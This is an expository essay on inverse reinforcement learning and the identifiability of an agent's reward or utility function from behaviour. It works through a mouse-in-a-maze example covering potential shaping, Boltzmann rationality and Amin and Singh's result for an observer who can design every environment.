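# Inferring an agent's utility function from its behaviour in all possible environments

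## What would it mean to recover a utility function from behaviour?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all try to infer what an agent wants from what it does, whether the agent is a shopper, an animal, a driver or a computer program. In machine learning this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Arora and Doshi (2018) define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify them by hand. In practice the observer never has enough data or computing power. If both were unlimited, and the observer could see what the agent would do in every possible situation, would that behaviour be enough to identify the agent's goals?

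A mouse is in a maze with four rooms. One holds cheese, one holds water, one is the mouse's nest, and one is empty except for a bright lamp. The mouse goes to the cheese room, perhaps because it wants the cheese, or perhaps because it wants to get away from the lamp and that room is the farthest from it. The experimenter can't tell which from this maze alone, but she can build more mazes, including one with the lamp next to the cheese. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses a mouse as one of its motivating cases, and proves that an experimenter who can choose any mazes can recover a perfectly rational agent's goal as fully as theory allows.

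IRL as a field starts with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), in which Ng and Russell asked which goals would make an observed policy the best one available. The two uses they had in mind were teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

### The maze as a decision problem

An *environment* consists of the states an agent can be in (here the rooms and corridors), the actions it can take, and the *dynamics*, which give the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward function* $R$ is separate from the environment and assigns each state a number $R(s)$ for how good it is. (Some writers assign the number to a state and an action together, or to the move from one state to the next.) A *policy* $\pi$ gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability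 of each action if the agent acts partly at random. An environment, a reward function and a discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and early reward counts for more than late. The value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

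$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. Amin and Singh list $\gamma$ as part of the environment, which seems a little odd for a mouse, since an experimenter can move walls but can't change how patient the mouse is.

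Changing the discount factor can change the best choice even when the utility function stays the same. Suppose the mouse is at a junction, with water worth 2 one step to the left and cheese worth 5 eight steps to the right. Everything else is worth 0, and the experimenter lifts the mouse out as soon as it reaches the water or the cheese. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and going right is worth $0.9^8 \times 5 \approx 2.15$, so the mouse does better to go for the cheese. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and the same utilities, the figures are 1.6 and about 0.84, so it does better to take the water.

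What the mouse does also depends on how well it works all this out. A *planner* is the map from a reward function to a policy, and it takes in all of an agent's skill, errors and biases. The *optimal planner* makes no errors. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and acting perfectly ever after. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

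This is Bellman's equation. With finitely many states and actions it has exactly one solution, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain in their survey of how economists and computer scientists have attacked the problem. The optimal planner picks an action with the highest value:

$$\pi^*(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

No animal is this good, and so a softer rule is in wide use. The *Boltzmann-rational planner* chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

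$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour approaches the optimal planner's. At the junction above, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the mouse heads for the cheese about 59% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and about 97% of the time if $\beta = 10$.

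This formula can be explained in more than one way. In machine learning, as Rawat and Rust describe, a close variant arises when the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, which makes random choice the best policy. Economists usually assume that the agent chooses perfectly, but on the basis of something the observer can't see, so its choices only look random. The same choice frequencies could therefore come from a mouse that makes mistakes or from one that makes none but smells something the experimenter does not.

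### Utilities from lotteries

A reward function is one way of writing down what an agent wants. A more general way is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome or to each whole *history*, the sequence of observations and actions the agent has gone through so far. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), for example, defines it over complete trajectories, including the parts of the world that the agent never sees. A mouse that wants to visit the nest exactly once has a utility function over histories, but assigning numbers to rooms can't express it unless the state also counts visits.

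In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first full theorem on recovering a utility function from choices. Frank Ramsey had proposed the central device in 1926 without a full proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the theorem with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order doesn't determine how far apart the utilities are, since Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 or of 1, 2 and 100. The gaps matter when outcomes depend on chance. An even gamble between utilities of 2 and 4 has an expected utility of 3, so it beats an even gamble between 0 and 5, which has an expected utility of 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's expected utility to 5, so the second gamble wins.

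So the observer offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise. The observer adjusts $p$ until the traveller is indifferent between the two. If that happens at $p = 3/4$, and we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and of Cardiff to 1, then Bangkok has utility $3/4$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the conditions under which this works for every lottery at once. There are four of them. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Under continuity, if B lies somewhere between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same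 proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of outcome $O_k$, for some function $u$. Any other function that does the same job has the form $au + b$ with $a > 0$. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant in this way is a *positive affine transformation*. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, and the new scale is just $4u + 1$.

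This leftover freedom is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The expectation of $au + b$ is $a$ times the expectation of $u$, plus $b$, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same when $a$ is positive. The same holds for reward functions and the optimal planner. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, which Amin and Singh describe as background reward that the agent gets for free. Multiplying by a positive number only changes the units, like converting dollars to cents. On their account, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same incentives.

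Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the run never ends. If the mouse can leave the maze and stop collecting rewards, a bonus for every step inside gives it a reason to stay. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling $\beta$, so the choice of units is arbitrary only if $\beta$ can be adjusted to compensate. Utilities also cannot be compared between people when the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Two travellers may make identical choices among all lotteries even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other sees it only as the least bad option.

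Every action in a maze is a lottery over what happens next. The experimenter can fit one corridor with a trapdoor that drops the mouse into the cheese room with probability $p$ and into the lamp room otherwise. A second corridor of the same length leads to the water, and the door locks behind the mouse wherever it ends up. The experimenter can then vary $p$ until the mouse's choice switches. If the mouse is an optimal planner, the switching point gives water's position on the scale between lamp and cheese, just as it did for Bangkok. A single fixed maze offers only the lotteries its corridors contain, which is why the question is about *all possible* environments.

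### An observer with unlimited means

Observing an agent's behaviour could at most reveal its *complete policy*, the full table of what it would do after every possible history. An environment affects the agent's choices only through what the agent observes, so this table covers its behaviour in every possible environment. Such a table will never exist for any interesting agent, because there are too many possible histories. With ten possible observations, four actions and twenty time steps, about $3 \times 10^{31}$ histories end at the twentieth observation. Ng and Russell wrote two of their three algorithms for an observer who knows the entire policy, and the third for what they considered the more realistic case, where the observer has only a finite set of recorded runs.

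The observer also gets unlimited computing power, a concession as large as the first. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has called the task of inferring a person's wants under these two concessions the "easy goal inference problem". Typical IRL methods solve a decision problem once for each candidate reward function. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep of the simplest solution method grows as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Ten continuous quantities, each cut into a hundred steps, give $10^{20}$ states. The optimal planner model also gives the *agent* unlimited computing power, which is a much bolder assumption about a real creature. Levine counts this assumption as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

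The idealised observer is also assumed to know what belongs in the table's action column, including whether a twitch of the whiskers counts as an action. In practice, somebody has to decide this. *IRL in General Environments* objects that IRL algorithms typically assume a finite set of states and often leave open how to turn raw observations into a record of the actions a person took, or of those they could have taken instead.

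People usually infer a utility function largely to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour offers hardly any guide to what a lower tax would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car owners value and used that to compute how they would respond to other tax rates. A complete policy leaves nothing to predict, but the utility function is still useful for judging which outcomes are better for the agent. The same study concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, which no table of behaviour could show. Somebody who wants to help an agent, or to build a machine that pursues the agent's goals more competently than the agent does, needs to know what those goals are.

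### What the question leaves open

Even this observer faces three separate questions: whether the agent has a utility function, whether its behaviour uniquely determines that function, and whether anyone could compute it.

Whether an agent has a utility function depends partly on what "having" one means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two options. Utility can be basic, with preferences following from it, or preferences can be basic, with utility only summarising them. Many economists go further and equate preference with choice. Preferences are then automatically complete, because the agent always does something, and a utility function is a compact description of what it does. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, the utility function is a hidden cause of the agent's choices,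 which are evidence about it but can mislead.

A utility function is *identifiable* if behaviour determines it, up to differences that change no choice. Not every utility function is identifiable. If the mouse cares about the phase of the moon, for example, its complete policy won't reveal this, because nothing it does in any maze affects the moon. Even when a utility function is identifiable, finding it may require a search that no physical computer could finish. The idealisation removes only this computational obstacle.

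The deeper difficulty is that an act depends on what the agent wants, what it believes, and how it plans. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting avoids the last two. Their lotteries come with stated probabilities, so the agent can't be mistaken about them, and the choices require no planning. In a maze, beliefs and planning both matter. Suppose the cheese is on the right and the mouse turns left. It may dislike cheese. It may love cheese but believe it is on the left, because it was there yesterday. Or it may want the cheese and know where it is, but be unable to plan a route with more than three turns. In Levine's example, a drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address. A drone with a perfect map and the aim of blocking the highway could land in the same spot. The complete policy has an entry for every history, but each entry shows only the joint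 effect of wants, beliefs and planning.

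## Why does behaviour in a single environment leave the goal open?

Suppose the mouse plans perfectly and knows its maze, so only its goal is unknown. The experimenter has one maze and knows what the mouse does in every room. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that would make such a policy optimal, and there are always infinitely many of them.

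### The rewards that fit a perfect planner

Write the rewards of the $d$ rooms as a column of numbers, $R$. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, in which row $s$ holds the chances of landing in each room after taking $a$ in room $s$. The table $P_\pi$ takes each of its rows from the action the mouse actually chooses in that room. A room's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the mouse goes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$. Solving for $V$ gives

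$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The policy is optimal exactly when the mouse can't gain by switching to another action in any room. It collects the reward of its present room whatever it does next, so only the value of the next room matters, and the requirement is $P_\pi V \geq P_a V$ in every row. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from Bellman's equation in this way. Putting in the expression for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

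$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Suppose a door joins every room of the maze to every other, and the mouse heads for the cheese from wherever it is and then stays there. Most of the inequalities are then duplicates, and the remaining three require the cheese room's reward to be at least as high as the water room's, the nest's and the lamp room's. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, exactly a quarter of the possible reward functions (by volume) satisfy these inequalities. They include the reward function of a mouse that cares only about cheese, and that of a mouse that hates the lamp, finds the other three rooms equally good, and happens to have settled on the cheese room. The water, nest and lamp rooms could rank in any order. A different maze, with the cheese room locked, would reveal more of that order.

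Each inequality is linear in $R$, so the reward functions that satisfy it lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Amin and Singh also bound the rewards above and below, so the reward functions that meet all the constraints form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. The zero reward is always in it, because setting $R = 0$ turns every inequality into $0 \geq 0$. A mouse that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so any behaviour is optimal for it.

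Amin and Singh point out that, as a result, an algorithm guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent must misjudge some agents that do have goals, because the indifferent agent can behave exactly like them. More experiments don't help, so Amin and Singh don't require an algorithm to identify the indifferent agent correctly. The experimenter could instead require the observed policy to be the *only* best one, which makes the inequalities strict and rules out the zero reward. In the four-room maze, this removes only the boundary where the cheese room ties with another, and the compatible rewards still fill a quarter of the cube.

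### Potential shaping

So far each room has had one reward. If rewards can also attach to moves between rooms, the observer has more freedom, and part of it takes a simple form. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is *potential shaping*. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from that theorem and ask what other changes to a reward leave behaviour alone.

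Take two rooms, A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 0 at A and a potential of 10 at B. Moving from A to B then gains $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. Each later step in B costs 1, because $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$. The discounted total for a mouse that moves to B and stays there is

$$9 - (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 9 - 9 = 0.$$

Going back and forth doesn't help the mouse either. Returning from B to A costs 10, and one step of delay discounts that to 9, which cancels the gain from the way in. In general, the potential of each room along the path enters once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, and only the starting room's potential is left over:

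$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The mouse can't change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in B, and nothing else. After shaping, it gets 9 for moving from A to B and 0 for each step it stays in B. The mouse behaves identically under both reward functions, so its behaviour in this environment doesn't show whether it enjoys living in B or moving there.

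Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, because a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state adds exactly $c$ per step. Shaping needs the same caution about runs that end. If the experimenter lifts the mouse out as soon as it reaches B, the mouse keeps the 9 because the run ends before that reward is taken back. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in any state where a run ends.

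### When the agent makes mistakes at known rates

A perfect planner shows only which action is best. A Boltzmann-rational agent also shows by how much, because the ratio of two choice probabilities depends on the difference in value:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big].$$

If the mouse turns right 80% of the time and left 20%, and $\beta = 1$, then turning right is worth $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ more than turning left. A perfect planner would always turn right, whether the difference was 1.39 or a thousandth of that. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when people compare pairs of recorded behaviours. If a judge errs more often on close calls, the error rate shows how much better one behaviour is than the other, but a judge who never errs shows only which is better. An observer can infer the size of the difference only if they know the exact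 form of the errors and see each comparison often enough to measure its error rate.

But even exact probabilities don't determine the rewards. With four rooms and four actions in each, the observer must find 16 rewards, one for each action in each room. The four probabilities in a room must sum to one, so the policy contains only 12 independent numbers. This leaves four numbers undetermined, one for each room, just as a potential has one number for each room.

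The formula for the missing part is cleanest for the close variant of the Boltzmann rule in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. There the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over its actions:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The choice rule becomes $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)]\big)$. Taking logarithms, substituting for $Q$ and rearranging gives

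$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows $\pi$, $P$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but not $V$, and any function of the state can serve as $V$. If an arbitrary function $f$ replaces $V$ in the reward, then $Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + f(s)$. The smoothed maximum of this over the actions is $f(s)$, because the probabilities sum to one. So $f$ is the value function for that reward, and the observed policy is the best one. Two different choices of $f$ give rewards that differ by potential shaping. For the plain Boltzmann-rational agent, the only change is to subtract the log-probability of the most likely action in each state, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity is the same.

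If we choose $f = 0$, the reward for each action is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$. With $\beta = 1$, an action the mouse takes 70% of the time has a reward of about $-0.36$, and one it takes 30% of the time has a reward of about $-1.20$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward in a proof because it makes the value of every state zero. An agent with this reward has nothing to plan for, because it simply prefers the actions it takes more often. This reward still fits the data perfectly, as Rawat and Rust also note, so a perfect fit is no evidence that an inferred reward is the true one.

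Behaviour can narrow down the reward much further if we know that rewards depend only on the room and not on the action. Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that such a reward is determined up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones whose shaping term is the same for every action in a room. The maze with a door between every pair of rooms meets this condition. A maze fails it if every upstairs room leads only to downstairs rooms, and every downstairs room only to upstairs ones. The mouse must then alternate between floors, so its choices show which upstairs room and which downstairs room it likes best, but not whether it likes being upstairs more than being downstairs.

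### The economists' version

Economists had found that choices don't determine the reward six years before Ng and Russell's paper. The result comes from the study of *dynamic discrete choice*, in which people repeatedly pick from a short list of options with the future in mind, as when someone decides whether to keep a bus engine running or replace it. Rawat and Rust trace this result to several works, including one by Rust from 1994 and one by Magnac and Thesmar from 2002. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar also showed that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. Cao and colleagues stated the corresponding result in machine-learning terms in 2021.

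Kang proves that the economists' model with hidden influences and the machine learners' model with a bonus for spread-out choices give the same choice probabilities if the hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution (a roughly bell-shaped curve) with mean zero and matching scale.

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, called the *anchor action*. In the bus example, this action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. The observer can then infer how good the alternatives are from how often the agent takes the anchor action, and use this to work out every other reward. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, since it rules out no pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a wrong anchor still gives a perfect fit but makes the estimated rewards false. Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's point matters more for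 finding out what an agent wants. If the experimenter sets the reward for sitting still to zero in every room, she assumes that the mouse minds sitting under the lamp no more than sitting in its nest, and its behaviour in this maze cannot show whether she is wrong.

More recent work accepts the shaping family and either extends it or looks for a sensible member of it. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change over time, which gives the observer one free number per state at every time step, and look for the reward that changes least often. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, work with continuous states and pick one reward by least squares. They say that this selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.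 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to infinite sets of states and actions. For rewards built from a fixed list of features, they also show that the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But their error measure ignores reward changes that leave the agent's policy the same, so reducing the error does not narrow the shaping family.

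### Which uses of a reward suffer?

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. Skalse and colleagues group together reward functions that would produce the same data, so no amount of data of that kind can distinguish between members of a group. For each use, they also group reward functions that would lead to the same result. An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result.

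Besides shaping, they identify an ambiguity that comes from chance, which they call *S′-redistribution*. Suppose a trapdoor drops the mouse into the cheese room or the lamp room with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for the cheese room and 0 for the lamp room have the same average as rewards of 1 and 3, and the mouse's choice depends only on the average. Even an observer who knew the agent's $Q$-values could not tell these rewards apart. An observer who sees a Boltzmann-rational policy instead faces the ambiguity from potential shaping as well.

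A perfect planner's behaviour leaves the goal even more open. The observer can assign any value to each state, give each best action exactly the reward needed to achieve that value, and give every other action any reward too small to achieve it. Skalse and colleagues call this an *optimality-preserving transformation*. They prove that it accounts for all the remaining ambiguity if the planner takes each of its best actions some of the time. By contrast, a Boltzmann-rational agent's log-probabilities determine how far the other actions' rewards fall short.

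These ambiguities don't matter if a robot follows the best policy in the same maze, but they can matter if it falls short of that policy. One reward that fits the cheese-seeking mouse ranks water just below cheese, and another ranks the nest just below cheese. A robot trained on the wrong reward that never learns to reach the cheese could therefore end up in the wrong room. Skalse and colleagues raise this concern because practical learning algorithms often don't find the best policy.

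The problem gets worse when the maze changes. Suppose room A has two levers. The right one takes the mouse to B, from which it cannot return, and the left one does nothing. As before, the mouse gets 1 for each step in B, and shaping turns this into 9 for the move to B and nothing afterwards. An observer who records rewards by state and action will write this down as "9 for pulling the right lever in A", which fits perfectly. If the levers are then swapped, the real mouse pulls the left lever and goes to B, while a robot with the inferred reward stays in A and pulls the right lever forever, collecting 9 each time. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that are equivalent under one set of dynamics can lead to different behaviour under another. Attaching the 9 to the move from A to B instead of to the lever would have avoided this particular error.

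| Change to the reward | Best policy, same environment | Boltzmann-rational choices, same environment | Best policy, new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | unaffected | wrong, unless $\beta$ changes too | unaffected |
| Shaping attached to moves | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| Shaping averaged into actions | unaffected | unaffected | can be wrong |
| S′-redistribution | unaffected | unaffected | can be wrong |
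| Optimality-preserving transformation | unaffected | can be wrong | can be wrong |

Attaching rewards to moves, however, brings back the problem of redistribution. Before the swap, the left lever never took the mouse to B, so the observer could have assigned that move any reward without affecting the fit. After the swap, the left lever does take the mouse to B, so that reward matters. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: for any choice of rewards for each action in each state, some reward function fits the original environment perfectly and gives exactly those rewards, on average, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Their proof needs rewards that can depend on where the agent lands. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution disappears, but the lever problem remains.

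Fu and colleagues saw such a failure in a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe. They trained a simulated four-legged ant from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method whose learned reward absorbs the training dynamics, but learned to crawl with one that tries to separate the shaping term from the reward. The second method's guarantee holds only if every action has a deterministic outcome and the true reward depends on the state alone.

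## What can an observer who chooses every environment learn about a perfectly rational agent?

Swapping the two levers revealed a difference that the observer could never have found by watching only the original maze. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two grid worlds. Teaching a reward in the first leaves an ambiguity that can cause mistakes in the second, but teaching in the second yields a reward that works in both. Amin and Singh let the observer build any environment on a fixed set of states and see the agent's full policy in each one. They prove that this observer can recover a perfectly rational agent's reward function, except for its zero and its unit, from a small number of environments.

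### What no experiment could reveal

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of failure. One, *experimental unidentifiability*, occurs when the environments tried so far don't separate two reward functions but another environment would. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, but less, and pass through y only when that doesn't lengthen its path. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y and stays there when y is four steps away and x is eleven, the reward at y must be at least $\gamma^7$ times the reward at x, or about 48% of it with $\gamma = 0.9$.

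*Representational unidentifiability* is whatever remains after every possible experiment. Amin and Singh call two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same set of optimal policies in every environment built on the same states:

$$\mathrm{OPT}(E, R) = \mathrm{OPT}(E, R') \quad \text{for every } E.$$

The observer can choose environments with any actions, dynamics and discount factor. Amin and Singh treat the difference between equivalent rewards as a matter of notation, and count an observer as successful if it finds any reward equivalent to the true one.

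Rewards that differ only by a positive affine transformation are equivalent, because such a transformation never changes the best policy. The harder half of the theorem is that no other rewards are equivalent. To prove it, Amin and Singh rescale every reward function so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes any two functions that differ only by a positive affine transformation identical. If two rescaled functions still differ, agents maximising them will behave differently in some environment. That environment needs only two actions, each with the same effect from every room, so the mouse only has to compare where they lead.

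Suppose two mice disagree about which room is worst. The first mouse gives the lamp room a utility of 0. The second gives it more than 0 and ranks the nest last. The observer chooses an environment where one action always leads to the lamp room and the other always leads to the nest. The second mouse's only optimal policy is to always go to the lamp room. The first mouse either prefers the nest or finds the two rooms equally bad, in which case every policy is optimal for it. Either way, the two mice have different sets of optimal policies. The same construction works for mice that disagree about the best room.

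That leaves two mice that agree about the best and worst rooms but disagree about one in between. Suppose the water room is worth 0.3 to the first mouse and 0.5 to the second. One action leads to the water room, and the other is a gamble that leads to the best room with probability 0.4 and to the worst room otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.4 per step to both mice, so the first always gambles and the second always goes to the water room.

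The definition compares whole sets of optimal policies, but the observer sees only one policy from the set in each environment. Amin and Singh must therefore make an exception for an agent with a constant reward, because it can behave like an agent with any other reward. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent takes each of its best actions some of the time, so an indifferent mouse would try every action. They concede that this assumption may be demanding.

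### Thirty environments for a thousand states

Amin and Singh also give a procedure for finding the reward, which begins with a knockout tournament to find the best room. The experimenter pairs up the rooms and seals each pair off from the rest. In each room $s$, one action keeps the mouse where it is and the other takes it to the partner room $s'$. If the mouse stays, then $R(s) \geq R(s')$, and if it leaves, then $R(s') \geq R(s)$. The mouse's patience doesn't affect its choice, because it is comparing an endless stay in one room with an endless stay in the other.

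With 1,024 rooms, a single environment holds 512 of these contests. The next environment pairs the winners in 256 contests, and after ten environments one room is left, which is at least as good as any other. A similar tournament in which the losers advance finds the worst room in ten more environments.

The experimenter then makes the best and worst rooms inescapable. In every other room, the mouse can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst room with probability $\alpha$ and to the best room with probability $1-\alpha$. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth $1-\alpha$, so the mouse takes it when $1-\alpha$ is greater than the reward of its present room. If the water room is worth 0.3, the search goes as follows:

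| Chance of the worst room | Worth of the gamble | The mouse's choice | Water room's reward lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | gambles | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | stays | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | gambles | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.6875 | 0.3125 | gambles | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 0.71875 | 0.28125 | stays | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |
| 0.703125 | 0.296875 | stays | 0.296875 and 0.3125 |

Each choice halves the range, so the chance of the worst room approaches 0.7 and the estimate of the reward approaches 0.3. After ten gambles the range is 1/1,024 wide. A single environment can use a different value of $\alpha$ for each of the 1,022 remaining rooms, so ten environments are enough to estimate all their rewards to this precision.

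The total is about 30 environments. Doubling the number of rooms adds two, and halving the permitted error adds one. Amin and Singh express this as $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ experiments for $d$ states and an error of at most $\epsilon$. The experimenter could reduce the total to about 20 by running the two tournaments at the same time after the opening round, which is possible because the winners and losers of that round are different rooms.

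The number of environments is so small because the observer sees the agent's full policy in each one. The 30 environments contain about 12,000 separate contests and gambles. An experimenter who could only watch single runs would have to put the mouse down in one room after another to see the same choices.

The second stage is a maze version of the traveller's choice between Bangkok and a lottery. Decision theorists call this kind of choice the *standard gamble*. Here each outcome is an endless stay in a room, and the mouse shows its preference by moving or staying put. The inferred reward is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is why only its zero and unit remain arbitrary.

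### What the observer has to take for granted

The result holds only if the mouse plans perfectly, knows the dynamics of every maze it enters, and has the same reward function in all of them. The number of states must be finite, and the experimenter must divide the world into states the same way the mouse does. She must also be able to build mazes with any dynamics she chooses.

The procedure does not check whether the mouse is a perfect planner. It produces a number for every room whatever the mouse does, so it would assign a reward function even to a mouse that chose by tossing a coin. A careful observer might notice contradictions, such as a room that lost its contest but later scored higher in the gambles than the winner. But the final estimate uses only the gambles, and the guarantee does not cover agents that make mistakes. The problem is much harder for an observer who doesn't know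 how the agent plans.

False beliefs distort the inferred utilities even if the mouse plans perfectly. Suppose the mouse overestimates the probability that a gamble leads to the worst room by 0.1 every time. It then stops gambling at a true probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, and the experimenter concludes that the water room is worth 0.4 instead of 0.3. A real mouse would have to learn the odds of each new gamble by trying it, and its behaviour while learning would not be the policy that the theorem requires.

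In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh require only part of the reward to stay the same. This part is unknown, and a person brings it to every task, such as concern for health or for moral rules. The other part is known and belongs to the task, such as a reward for parking the car. If the observer can also choose the known part, she no longer needs the gambles. In each room the mouse can stay or go to a fixed reference room, and the observer adds a bonus or a penalty for staying. A mouse that stays until the penalty reaches 0.3 values that room at 0.3 more than the reference room. Ten such tasks are enough to find rewards between $-1$ and 1 to within a thousandth, however many rooms there are.

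This method also fixes the unit of reward, leaving only an added constant undetermined. If the experimenter knows what a food pellet is worth to the mouse, she can measure the value of every room in pellets. Without the pellets, multiplying all of a perfect planner's rewards by the same positive number wouldn't change its choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), call the missing scale natural for this reason. Their own agents, by contrast, get a bonus for spreading out their choices, so the frequencies of those choices carry information about the scale. The pellets fix the unit only if the mouse adds them to its other rewards at a known rate, and its behaviour alone can't establish that rate.

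The requirement about states is easy to overlook. Suppose the mouse likes the cheese room when hungry but finds it dull when full. If the experimenter treats these two states as one, the room has no single reward for her to find, but her search will still return a number. The same problem arises if the mouse wants to visit the nest exactly once. After the opening tournament, every gamble in the procedure leads to a permanent stay, so the procedure doesn't test whether the mouse enjoys variety. Amin and Singh can leave such tests out because they assume that the value of a life in the maze is the discounted sum of the rewards of the rooms the mouse visits.

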